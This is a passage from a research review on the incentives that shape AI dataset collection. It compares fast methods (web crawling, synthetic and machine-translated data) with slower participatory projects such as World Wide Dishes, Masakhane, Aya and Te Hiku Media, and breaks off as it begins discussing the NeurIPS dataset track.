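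A better test would follow the same authors over time. Researchers could compare the datasets a laboratory released in its busiest years with those from quieter years, or data collected just before a conference deadline with data collected just after. Datasets have no common quality scores like those Hill and Stein used for protein structures, so the researchers would first have to check samples of each dataset by hand.

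### Motives and abandoned projects

Papers usually describe what a team did but not why. Anyone can count the women in the IKEA Assembly videos, but learning why the team kept an unbalanced sample took an interview. The same imbalance in another dataset might come from indifference or from a careful study of a workplace where most people are men.

Missing details are just as hard to interpret. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that annotators may have been paid or trained even if a paper doesn't mention it. Some researchers may leave out details deliberately because they fear, like one of Orr and Crawford's interviewees, that admitting weaknesses invites rejection. In that case, the incentives that lead to weak data would also make it harder to detect by counting papers.

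Analyses of published papers leave out projects that never led to a paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 teams plan community-led datasets and 20 finish, while another 100 plan scraped datasets and 90 finish. Someone counting papers would find 20 community-led datasets and 90 scraped ones, and might conclude that few researchers wanted to work with communities, when equal numbers did and most of the community projects were never finished. Persuasion would help if researchers lacked interest, but these teams would need longer grants and more help.

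Funders' records could fill part of this gap. Matching the dataset projects that a funder supported with the datasets and papers that followed would show how many teams finished and how long they took. Rejected applications would show how many others had wanted to start, but the records would not include researchers who never applied.

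## Measured comparisons of fast and slow collection

Interviewees blame haste for poor data, but published papers rarely report how long a dataset took to make. A few teams have collected or labelled similar material in faster and slower ways and compared the results, which gives some evidence on whether speed harms data.

### Three sources of Southeast Asian images

In *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) tried three methods while building SEA-VL, a collection of images that reflect Southeast Asian cultures. They asked contributors for their own photographs, filtered images already on the web, and used image generators to make new ones.

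An average of 2.6 people checked each contributed photograph and rated its cultural relevance on a five-point scale. Raters judged only small samples of the web images. The captions were scored out of three.

| | Contributors' own photos | Filtered web images |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 85 days | 4 days |
| Images | About 10,000, of which 8,018 accepted | About 1.27 million |
| Judged relevant | At least 89% | About 85% |
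| Caption score | 2.94 | 2.42 |
| Images per day | 94 accepted | 317,500 |
| Relevant images per day | 84 | 270,000 |

The last two rows follow from the others. The share of relevant images was about four percentage points lower for crawling than for contributors, but crawling yielded relevant images more than 3,000 times as fast. That ratio is approximate because Cahyawijaya and colleagues also give a lower total of about 495,000 images for the crawl, and samples from COYO, one of their web sources, scored only 78–82% for relevance. Even with 495,000 images at 78% relevance, crawling would yield about 97,000 relevant images a day, over 1,100 times the contributors' rate.

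This result is awkward for advocates of slow collection. A team that only wanted many pictures recognisably from Southeast Asia would be right to crawl the web, and its choice would make sense even without distorted incentives.

The comparison favors the crawl in some ways. The times are in calendar days, not hours worked, and the crawler started with photographs that other people had spent years taking and posting. The web images also got far less checking. Having an average of 2.6 people spend ten seconds on each of the 1.27 million images would have taken more than 9,000 hours. Without that checking, a 15% error rate leaves about 190,000 irrelevant images, nearly 24 times the number of photographs that contributors supplied. The caption gap is wider than the relevance gap, but the caption scores appear to come from images in other datasets, so they are weak evidence about the two collections.

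A relevance score also counts all relevant images equally, so the ten-thousandth picture of a famous temple adds as much as the first picture of a fishing boat from a village with little presence online. The score doesn't reflect whether the photographer agreed to this use or who owns the picture. Local contributors can photograph things that a crawler cannot find because no one has posted them, or decide that a ceremony is not for outsiders to see. They may also be able to write captions in a local language that captioning software handles badly. The experiment did not measure any of these considerations, which are most of the reasons people give for participatory collection.

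### Generated images since SEA-VL

Cahyawijaya and colleagues judged their generated images unusable because they often misrepresented the region's traditions. Image generators have improved a lot since, and that judgment now looks out of date, at least for test questions. In *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to make 4,916 images of everyday things, such as foods and sports, from 16 regions, then tested whether models could identify the region. The models' accuracy was within 1.7 points of their accuracy on real images that people had picked. With images from an older generator, it had been more than 21 points lower than on real images.

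That shows that models can recognise what the pictures depict, but not that people from the region would accept them. A stereotyped picture may be easier to place than a typical one. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) used a harder test, with criteria informed by the communities that use each object. An image had to meet every criterion to pass, and the vast majority failed. GPT-Image-1, the newest of the five generators, did best. It got the colour and material of saris right but sometimes left out the pleats and drape, and some of its braille notetakers had invalid braille. The research team did the scoring, not the communities. Stronger generators have come out since, so the failure rate has probably fallen.

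Generated images can also train other models. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, separately for each country. For one benchmark they used just 100 synthetic images per country, made by three commercial generators. They then subtracted the original model's parameters, θ₀, from the fine-tuned ones to get a "cultural vector", τ, and added part of it back:

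new model = θ₀ + α × τ

The model is unchanged when α is 0 and fully fine-tuned when α is 1. Malakouti and colleagues mostly used 0.7, because a smaller α reduces exaggeration. GPT-4o, a language model, rated the results for cultural alignment, invented content and exaggeration. The combined score, on a scale of one to five, rose from 3.75 to 4.46 on one benchmark and from 4.26 to 4.39 on another.

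In a separate comparison across ten countries, native raters preferred the model trained on synthetic images to one trained on real images 62.1% of the time, although exaggeration was higher with synthetic images. Malakouti and colleagues point out that web crawling can bring in irrelevant photographs, which may have put the model trained on real images at a disadvantage. Photographs taken and checked by local people might do better. The commercial generators also learned from enormous numbers of real images, so synthetic data still depends on earlier collection work.

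Sometimes there is no slowly collected dataset to compare with. *NormViz* (2026) used generated images to teach models about cultural norms because no large collection of real images of those norms existed. The descriptions of the norms came from text crawled from the web, so customs that people seldom write about online were probably missing from the images too.

### Translated and machine-written text

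A quick way to get text in a language with few documents is to machine-translate it from English. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which covers 36 languages, compared Norwegian models trained on translated text with others trained on Norwegian web text. Translated text gave better results, but its English source was also of higher quality than the Norwegian web pages, which could account for all the improvement. The paper recommends using translated text to supplement native text, not replace it, partly to keep idioms and local references.

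*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) tested translation in two West African languages with much less text online than Norwegian, which is well served by translation software. Fongbe has far less text online than Hausa. Human raters gave the best system's Hausa translations 4.46 out of 5, good enough for training data after some filtering. The best Fongbe score was 2.20, and two systems scored about 1. Adding these Fongbe translations to a training set would introduce more noise than useful signal.

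The systems, which included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were no longer the strongest by the time the paper appeared, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. But machine translation works best for languages that already have plenty of text, and fails for those where people most need an alternative to fieldwork. So a curator working in Fongbe or Kidaw'ida has less choice between fast and slow collection than one working in Hausa.

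Models can tolerate some noise in their training data when the translation is passable. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), quality filters discarded about half of the translated Hindi training examples, but keeping the noisy ones did not necessarily make the model worse. Small amounts of good translated data helped noticeably.

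Human checks of machine-made text can be less reassuring than they seem. *UPDESH* (2025) reports that only 27 of about 10,000 human ratings of its synthetic data for 13 Indian languages were zero on a scale from 0 to 2, but this does not show how much of the text was merely acceptable. Automated judges were weaker on culturally sensitive material, where a curator would most like to save native speakers' time.

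Shortcuts in test data can also make a model look worse than it is. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) compared machine-translated instructions with versions adapted to each language and culture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in Yoruba was 7.1% higher on the adapted version, probably because translation errors had made some instructions hard to follow. Smaller models benefited less consistently, and one did much worse on part of the adapted Arabic test.

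### Google's mix of three sources

Projects can also combine fast and slow methods. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team mostly from Google Research collected lists of dishes, clothes, festivals, landmarks and other cultural items. The team began with Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. Collecting from it was cheap, but it had gaps for many non-Western countries.

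Stepanyan and colleagues then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for items that Wikidata lacked, 30 at a time for ten rounds, which gave up to 300 candidates for each topic in each country. Checking them all would have cost too much, so the team ranked the candidates by how often they appeared in web searches and sent the least popular 30% to native annotators, reasoning that a model is most likely to make up obscure items. Three annotators judged each one, and a single "yes" was enough to keep it, since a dish may be familiar in only one part of a country. At most 90 of every 300 candidates therefore got a human check, and the team acknowledges that the rest may contain errors.

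Finally, they paid people in nine countries to contribute items from their own communities, which added about 200 items per topic that the other methods had missed. The two automated methods covered seven topics in 29 countries, or 203 combinations of topic and country. The community method, which was the slowest, covered three topics in nine countries, or 27 combinations, about 13% as many.

Stepanyan and colleagues attribute this to limited time and money, and recommend extending community collection to every country and topic if resources allow. They sensibly spent their budget on cuisine, clothing and festivals, because landmarks and historical events already made up about 90% of what they had collected. Participation was narrow because Google had chosen the topics and countries, although contributors could name festivals unknown to Google. The project also used one main language per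 country, which Stepanyan and colleagues admit is a poor fit for India or Nigeria.

### Time limits, pay and label quality

*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how viewing time affects labelling. After some practice, 30 paid workers in the United States each sorted 250 photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see each photograph for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, and let everyone take as long as they liked to click an answer.

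| Viewing time | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the dog looked small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 88.3% | 68.8% |
| 1 second | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| 2.5 seconds | 96.0% | 88.1% |

Increasing the time from a tenth of a second to a full second helped a lot, but further increases did not. Lim and colleagues suggest that boredom may explain the small drop in the slowest group, but with only ten workers per group, the drop could be chance. Several people in that group complained that the wait was too long.

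Combining several workers' answers corrected most of the errors. When Lim and colleagues sampled three workers and kept only photographs with a two-thirds majority, the labels were at least 99.5% correct in every group. But only about 161 of the 250 photographs reached a majority in the fastest group, compared with 212 in the group with a one-second limit. A curator could send the rest back for a slower look, but one in a hurry might drop them and lose many of the difficult pictures a model will meet in use, a problem Sambasivan and colleagues called brittleness.

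These results don't transfer easily to Google's chatbot raters. A question about a dog's breed has a correct answer even if the worker doesn't know it, and most people gain little from looking for more than a second, but a rater checking a fact needs enough time to find a reliable source. On subjective questions, a majority vote also discards disagreement that some curators want to keep.

Lim and colleagues proposed time limits partly to make pay fairer. Most platforms pay a flat rate per task based on an estimate of how long it takes, and the estimate can be badly wrong. In earlier research they cite, workers in one study were paid 168% more than necessary, and those in another were paid 16% less than the intended minimum wage. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, takes a different view of time limits and recommends against excessive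 ones. It warns that flat rates encourage workers to put speed ahead of accuracy and leave careful ones with a very low hourly wage, and it recommends fair hourly rates based on observed times, with more pay for harder items.

A company can see the labels but not how much care went into them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats this difficulty as a statistical problem. The company estimates each annotator's commitment from the labels and designs the payment so that careful work pays best. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, such a scheme can't reward care that can't be detected from the labels.

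### Does regional data make a better regional model?

In *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026) tested whether highly relevant data improves a model for the people who will use it. They trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on SEA-VL, other images from the region and instructions translated into the region's languages. They then took a weighted average of the regional and original models' parameters. The best mixture gave the regional model a weight of only 10%.

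| Version of Gemma 3 | SEA-VQA (questions about Southeast Asian culture) | Food questions, region only | General cultural questions, region only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0 | 60.1 | 67.8 |
| 10% regional | 61.7 | 60.2 | 69.5 |
| Regional only | 41.9 | 48.6 | 36.2 |

One score rose by half, and the other two barely moved. Training on regional data without merging made the model much worse on two of the three tests, because it lost general skills. But native speakers rated the unmerged and merged models almost equally, at 2.23 and 2.22 on a ranking scale where the original model got 2.09. Benchmark scores may therefore differ from users' judgments of whether a model has improved.

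More local material did not always help. Adding a dataset about the region's food reduced performance by 42%, perhaps because it narrowed what the model learned. Training on only a fifth of the translated instructions reduced performance by 70%, so quantity mattered in this experiment. This result favours fast methods.

The study shows that regional content can help, but it can't show that slow collection helped. Contributors' photographs are about 0.6% of SEA-VL, most of its images came from the web, and the training mix also included machine-translated text. A direct test, inexpensive by the field's standards, would train the same model separately on the 8,018 contributed photographs and on 8,018 web images, then compare the results on subjects that are rare online.

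### What it would cost to pay for training text

The largest datasets are the text collections behind language models, and companies have mostly scraped them for almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the same amount of text from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

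cost = words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85

Kandpal and Raffel's estimate comes to about $2.14 per thousand words, or roughly $2.1 billion for a trillion words. Across 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, the training text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was cheap to train. Among ten organisations that train large models, the text would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight and more than the entire annual revenue at three.

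Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures for the cost of writing text. At their rates, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but producing its 15th edition cost about $32 million. They also note that their paper would have taken two hours to write at the assumed speed, but it took considerably longer.

In another respect, the estimate may be too high. A company would license existing writing if it could, rather than commission a trillion words from scratch, and the price of a licence depends on what the owner will accept, not on typing time. Much web text was also written for other purposes, and its writers may already have earned something from it. Kandpal and Raffel discuss the objection that a model learns from text much as a person does, and that people do not owe the author of every useful blog post a share of their salary. They also acknowledge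 that compulsory payment could leave only the richest companies able to train large models. As alternatives, they suggest royalties, text whose creators allow free use, and research into models that learn from less data.

The size of the cost gap matters more to the argument about incentives than the exact price. Better credit for dataset curators would not persuade a company to spend billions on text it can copy, so slow collection is unlikely to replace scraping for general training data. It has a better chance with smaller datasets, such as those used to test a model or adapt it to a place. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, the Kidaw'ida team's 30,000 sentences would cost only about $640, assuming ten words each. But a price per word excludes salaries, recruitment, recording and checking, which make up most of the cost of such a project.

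## Reports from participatory data projects

The SEA-VL team counted how many images each method produced per day, which leaves out how organisers persuade people to contribute, what they give them in return, and whether the work continues after the first release. The organisers of five other projects have published accounts that cover some of this. They were a team linked to a student society, a network of African researchers, an AI company, a Māori broadcaster and a university group, so they did not all face the same incentives.

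### World Wide Dishes

*The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) describes how Hall, Dalal and colleagues made World Wide Dishes, a collection of text and photographs about regional dishes for testing image generators and language models. It records dishes in finer detail than one large food dataset, which lists a single dish called "pottage" for eight African countries, although each country cooks its own version.

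A researcher at the University of Oxford started the project in October 2023. The team opened a website in February 2024, recruited helpers in March and ran a month-long campaign in April. By the end of April the dataset had 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. Twelve organisers and more than 170 other people took part. In May the organisers wrote it up for the dataset track of a machine learning conference, fitting the whole project into one conference cycle.

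An Oxford student society supported the project, and companies including Google donated computing. The organisers wanted to pay contributors but had no money for it. Contributors got a public acknowledgement if they wanted one, and a leaderboard showed which countries had sent in the most dishes.

The project relied on *community ambassadors*, participation brokers who came from the regions they covered. All the organisers also served as ambassadors. Hall and colleagues divide the ambassadors' work into building trust, making it easy to take part, and supplying cultural context.

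Trust came mostly from existing relationships. An ambassador for Egypt received few contributions after posting appeals on social media, so she wrote to people individually. A Nigerian ambassador had organised free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years and thought this reassured people that nobody was taking advantage of them.

The team adapted its website, consent form and communication channels to make it easier to take part. Ambassadors asked for a website that worked over slow 2G connections, and 62% of contributors used phones. People could read the consent form in their own languages but still found it hard to understand, so the team wrote a short version and explained terms such as "cookies". Contributors asked for WhatsApp groups instead of mailing lists, and the team set them up. An ambassador filled in the form for people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who could not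 get online.

Contributors often got cultural context from relatives, phoning mothers and grandmothers about dishes they had grown up eating but could not describe. Contributors also suggested fields that the organisers added to the form and would not have thought of themselves, such as the utensils people use and the time of day they eat a dish. An ambassador who noticed that Nigeria's Hausa community was under-represented asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website. The organisers had chosen food as the subject, but contributors influenced what the team recorded about it.

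The team wanted to release the dataset openly, so every photograph had to be the contributor's own or carry a licence that allowed reuse. Many people uploaded pictures they had found online. Ambassadors held teaching sessions on licensing, and the organisers deleted images whose origin they could not establish. The final dataset had 372 images, of which only 71 were contributors' own. The rest were openly licensed or royalty-free, including some the organisers had found online. Hall and colleagues say the rules left them with a smaller and less representative dataset than they wanted. A team that scrapes images without checking the rights avoids this loss, and its dataset will look bigger to reviewers.

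The 2025 paper still gives the total from April 2024, so large-scale collection seems to have ended with the campaign, although the organisers have kept in touch with contributors. The team credited the ambassadors' work in a second paper, written for researchers who study cooperative work. They had a reason to describe the dataset because machine learning had a dataset track, but the organisers felt the social side needed its own paper.

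### Masakhane's long author lists

Masakhane is a volunteer network that began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning event. It set out to build machine translation for African languages and to train African researchers to work on it. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at five major language-processing conferences were African. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues report in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) that the network grew to more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries within a year.

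Anyone could join, whatever their education. Members met online each week, voted on agendas and shared notes for those who missed meetings. Tutorials showed beginners how to train a translation system on Google's free computing service, and a Google Cloud grant paid for the larger systems. By 2020, 33 participants had contributed 46 benchmarks, each for a pair of languages they had chosen.

Masakhane offered contributors authorship. Its later 2020 paper names almost 50 authors, including people at software companies, a dental technology college and South Africa's parliament. The first name listed is the mathematical symbol meaning "for all", which stands for the whole community. In the network's earlier paper, *Masakhane* (2020), the authors randomised the order of their names in protest at the status that researchers attach to it. More than ten participants went on to publish at conference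 workshops. Masakhane thus got round the credit problem by giving authorship, the publication system's own reward, to people whom that system usually leaves out.

Little of this work was slow data collection, however. Most of the translation systems were trained on JW300, an existing collection of religious texts that missionaries had produced in many languages. Members collected new data on a smaller scale. Nigerian members translated their own theses and religious stories into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian member ran sessions with Damara speakers to record phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

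The benefit of involving speakers is clearer in the testing. In ten days, eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations, in nine languages, of text from TED talks and a COVID-19 survey. Nekoto and colleagues then scored the systems with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human version. The Nigerian Pidgin system had scored 23 on religious text but scored 3 on the survey. In six of the nine languages, every score on the new material was lower than the score on religious text. The human versions were corrections of the system's own output, which usually raises the score, so the drop is more striking. The samples were small, and two people who corrected the same Hausa translations agreed only moderately, but without speakers the researchers would have had only the religious benchmark.

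*Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021), a survey of the field, credited Masakhane with covering more than 38 African languages in about two years. Members have since released datasets for news classification and question answering. In 2025, Hall and colleagues still described the network as active. By then Vukosi Marivate, one of the 2020 authors, was a leader of *Swivuriso*, which paid its speakers. Masakhane may have relied on volunteers partly because grants were lacking.

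### Aya and a company's support

The research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, organised Aya to improve how chatbots handle languages other than English. Chatbots learn to follow instructions from examples that pair a request with a good answer. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers wrote, edited and checked such examples. The project took a year, including eight months of writing and checking. It registered 2,997 people in 119 countries and released 204,114 examples in 65 languages.

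Volunteers earned points, which appeared on daily and weekly leaderboards. Those who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and Aya clothing, and the dataset's documentation listed the most active volunteers. If each contribution took five minutes, a hypothetical figure, a volunteer would need almost 42 hours to reach 500.

Cohere's support gave the project its own software, which worked on phones and computers and handled 182 languages and dialects. The project also had coordinators, a budget for gifts, and a use for the data, because the company was training a multilingual model at the same time. Volunteer groups often lack all of these. As in those groups, though, contributors worked without wages.

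Cohere's plans also limited the volunteers' influence. The organisers gave priority to 101 languages that an existing model already covered. Speakers of Wolof, which was not on the list, contributed so much that the organisers added it to the dataset. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the team had to exclude Wolof from training, probably because the starting model did not cover it. Volunteers did shape the dataset in other ways. Telugu speakers added a traditional form of poetry that chatbots knew little about, and contributors challenged the coordinators' assumptions about what counted as a language or a dialect.

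Money could not solve every problem. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar. Conflict also forced the volunteer who led the Armenian group to drop out. Couriers would not deliver thank-you gifts to Somalia or Yemen, and shipping one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

Even the Aya project needed fast methods to reach the scale that model training demands. Alongside the volunteers' examples, Cohere released about 2,500 times as many, 513 million, that it had made by applying templates to existing datasets or translating them. The volunteers' work remained useful to Cohere, which kept the Aya name for later multilingual models, including Aya 23 in 2024 and Aya Vision in 2025. Anyone may use the dataset, even commercially, so volunteers have no say over who profits from it.

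### Te Hiku Media and its archive

Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes. It began in 1990 and built up a large archive of recordings of native Māori speakers. According to *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022), transcribing these by hand was laborious, so the station decided to build a speech recogniser for Māori.

To collect recordings for its Māori speech model, the station Te Hiku started with its elders, explaining the purpose and asking them to read phrases aloud. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* quotes Keoni Mahelona, a leader of the project, as saying that this did not scale and that the station also needed children, middle-aged people and learners. Te Hiku then invited the public to record phrases online. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up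 to read over 200,000 phrases, giving the station more than 300 hours of speech.

*Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022), a press account of the campaign, reports that the team contacted every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings. One teacher recorded 4,000 phrases, or about six hours of speech if they were of average length for the campaign. She said that contributors still owned their recordings and that Te Hiku only looked after them.

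Ten days is much shorter than the year or more that the Kidaw'ida team spent on 56 hours. But the station had been broadcasting to these communities for nearly three decades, and it attributes the response to the trust this built. A slide in Mahelona's *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022) describes thirty years of gathering recordings, trust and accountability. A newcomer who copied only the competition probably wouldn't get the same result.

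Te Hiku's speech research was paid for in unusual ways. Mahelona credits a treaty claim over 4G radio spectrum with funding it, and a New Zealand government fund for Māori technology supported the speech recogniser from 2018. In 2019 Te Hiku also won national data science funding. It was the only successful applicant that was community-led and outside a university, which suggests that such funding would not normally have reached an organisation like it.

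Te Hiku avoided the pressure to publish because it wanted transcripts and did not need papers. It also avoided the shared-good problem because it could use the recogniser on its own archive whether or not anyone else benefited. It keeps the recordings under a guardianship licence rather than releasing them openly. This fits the shared-good model's prediction that organisations will invest more in data they keep, although Te Hiku's stated reason for the restriction is to protect Māori from exploitation. The restriction also makes it harder for outsiders to check Te Hiku's accuracy figures.

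An early version of the recogniser got 14% of words wrong, according to the abstract of a talk at the University of Cambridge. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. The measures may differ, so the improvement is uncertain. The station has used the recogniser to speed up the transcription of its archive and has built an online transcription service. A local company donated a year of hosting and computing for a separate Māori voice model, according to the 2026 article. Te Hiku has its own staff and a daily use for its tools, so it has a better chance of maintaining them after a grant ends.

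### Context experts and hate speech in Myanmar

Before Myanmar's 2020 election, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked with a local civil society group to detect hate speech in Burmese on Facebook. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *context experts* for local people who know a country's politics as well as its language. The partners recruited eight context experts through a call on political Facebook pages, paid them, and gave each a laptop and an internet connection.

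The team first adapted the United Nations' definition of hate speech. Legal experts in Yangon reviewed the guidelines and asked for a complete list of protected characteristics and a clear distinction between attacking a politician's decisions and attacking who the politician is. Three context experts then reviewed 128 Burmese hate terms from an online list and removed 56 that would have caught too many harmless posts. After adding a local organisation's list, the team searched public pages and collected 43,996 posts. Removing duplicates and very short posts left 5,646.

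For four days, each expert and a partner labelled the same 100 posts a day. The pairs then discussed their disagreements with a trainer before each expert labelled a share of the remaining posts alone. The final dataset had 225 hateful posts, about one for every 25 the experts read.

The training clearly made the experts stricter, but the evidence that it helped them agree on which posts were hateful is weak. Agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93%. Over the same period, the experts went from applying the hateful label in 286 of 800 judgements on the first day to 43 of 800 on the last, although the team had shuffled the posts. At those rates, labels assigned at random would have matched about 59% of the time at first and 90% at the end.

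The experts also tested the finished model on new posts and found that it flagged harmless posts containing words common in hate speech and missed hateful posts that avoided those words. People who knew less about Myanmar's politics might have overlooked the second kind of error.

Nkemelu and colleagues observed that their partners and other stakeholders valued AI but gave less thought to the slow work behind the data. They advise teams to explain to sponsors at the start why training local experts takes time and money. They don't describe how any sponsor came to accept this, so their paper is better evidence of the obstacle than of how to overcome it.

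The project also got less from its data than it might have, because Facebook's terms barred the team from sharing the posts. It published its word lists and guidelines instead. In August 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, closed the search tool the team had used, so another group can no longer repeat the collection in the same way. Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021. In their 2022 paper, the researchers warned that an authoritarian government could use such a detector against dissent, so maintaining the system might not have been a good thing.

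### Volunteer fatigue

Several of the five accounts describe uneven or short-lived participation, though none measures fatigue. A few people made most of the Aya contributions, while many made only one or two. Some languages never received enough examples to enter the Aya dataset. For World Wide Dishes, four people supplied Algeria's 85 dishes and one person supplied all 33 from the Philippines.

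People stop contributing for different reasons. Some get tired, some joined out of curiosity and never planned to stay, and the Burmese volunteers stopped because of a war. Organisers could better tell these reasons apart by tracking each person's weekly activity and asking those who leave why they did.

Short campaigns limit the demands on volunteers. Te Hiku's lasted ten days and World Wide Dishes' lasted a month. Masakhane set no quotas for its volunteer evaluators, who averaged about 64 translations each. But short campaigns work best for tasks that many people can do quickly, such as reading a phrase aloud. Transcribing and checking take longer, and the Puno Quechua project fell behind at that stage.

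The people who connect a project with its contributors may tire before the contributors do. Ambassadors for World Wide Dishes answered questions, reviewed entries and ran groups on their personal WhatsApp accounts, and one organiser worried about losing the boundary between work and private life. Some ambassadors were selective about whom they asked to contribute, because the work was unpaid and they were asking friends and relatives.

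Projects also draw on the same people. World Wide Dishes recruited through both Aya and Masakhane, and Aisha Alaagib is an author of both the Aya and World Wide Dishes papers. Experienced volunteers make a new project much easier to start. But if every project depends on them, their capacity limits how many projects the field can run, even when each one looks successful.

### What can stand in for pay?

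Authorship was available to very different shares of the people involved:

| Project | Named authors | People who took part | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masakhane, 2020 paper | Almost 50, plus a symbol for the community | More than 400 | Mentoring and training |
| Aya, dataset paper | 33 | 2,997 | Points, certificates, clothing |
| World Wide Dishes, 2025 paper | 11 | More than 180 | Public thanks, a leaderboard |
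| Te Hiku Media, 2022 article | The organisation | More than 2,500 in the campaign | A group prize, ownership of recordings |
| Myanmar hate speech | 4 | 8 context experts | Pay |

About one in eight Masakhane participants became an author of the 2020 paper, compared with about one in 90 for Aya. Authorship is most useful to people who want a research job or a place on a graduate course, and does little for a grandmother in Cameroon who explains a recipe over the phone. Sharing authorship widely may also reduce what each author gains, because a hiring committee may give little weight to the thirtieth name on a paper.

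Points and leaderboards cost little, but they reward quantity, and the multitask model predicts that people will take less care over anything that doesn't earn points. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that one or two people's interests may dominate the examples in some languages. A French set, for example, could contain many examples about France and almost none about Senegal.

A promise that data will benefit a community is more convincing when contributors can see who will use it. Te Hiku's contributors knew the station and could expect it to use their recordings for their own language. But Hall and colleagues doubted that better data could undo a long history of exclusion, and worried that telling people to take part or be left out puts unfair pressure on them. Some ambassadors felt uneasy about relying on contributors' sense of injustice to get unpaid work from them.

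Pay also lets organisers ask for things that volunteers might refuse. The Myanmar team could require people to work through 100 unpleasant posts a day and discuss their disagreements at length. Unpaid work favours people with free time and a good internet connection. More than two-thirds of Aya's registered users were aged 18 to 35, and about 68% were men, although where Cohere advertised could explain part of this.

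None of these projects compared paid and unpaid contributors, so they can't show whether pay would have crowded out people's interest, as Santy and colleagues fear. At least in projects with several thousand contributors, authorship and prestige seem to supplement pay for a minority. Community benefit can motivate many more people, but Te Hiku still offered a cash prize and had funded staff.

### Organisers as judges of their own work

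All five projects finished something and published an account of it. Teams whose projects collapsed are missing, as they are from the counts of published papers. The accounts therefore show that participatory collection is possible under certain conditions, but not how often it fails.

Researchers who report on their own projects also have reasons to see them favourably. Hall and colleagues analysed reflections from nine World Wide Dishes organisers and learned about contributors' experiences mainly through ambassadors. They acknowledge that their account is subjective. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of Masakhane respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. This percentage matches 32 of 37 people, and the network's first paper had 37 respondents. Members who had found no mentor and stopped participating were less likely to answer.

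As in the interviews with curators, unflattering details, such as Hall and colleagues' admission that they had deleted useful photographs, are easier to believe. Claims about quality need more support. Nkemelu and colleagues argue that context experts are essential, but they did not ask other Burmese speakers to label the same posts. Hall and colleagues call their data high-quality, but they did not compare it with photographs of dishes scraped from the web.

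To check the organisers' accounts, an outside researcher could interview a random sample of contributors, including people who contributed once and never came back.

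## The NeurIPS dataset track from 2021 to 2026

A team like the one behind World Wide Dishes can submit to a conference track for dataset papers. NeurIPS opened one in 2021, and its organisers have since published their rules, several yearly totals and a survey. These allow a rough comparison of the periods before and after a leading conference made datasets easier to publish. The comparison has no control group, and machine learning research grew quickly over the same years, so some of the change would have happened anyway.

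### Before the track

Vanschoren and Yeung, who chaired the new track, reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that NeurIPS had recently accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on a new dataset, and about ten a year that compared algorithms systematically across many datasets. They attributed these low numbers to weak incentives. A record score on a popular benchmark helped a paper get accepted, while tests on lesser-known real-world data were harder to publish. Many researchers therefore used whatever data was convenient, including toy problems.

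Reviewing was another obstacle. Under NeurIPS's double-blind review, authors and reviewers did not know each other's names, but authors cannot always move a dataset to an anonymous site. Datasets also raise questions that algorithms don't, such as how the authors collected the data, whether it is biased and whether it will stay available. The existing guidelines gave reviewers little help with these questions.

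The figure of five covers only one conference and excludes datasets introduced in papers about new methods. Language researchers could also already publish datasets at LREC. The figure is therefore good evidence of what NeurIPS rewarded, but a poor measure of how many datasets researchers were building.

### Rules written for datasets

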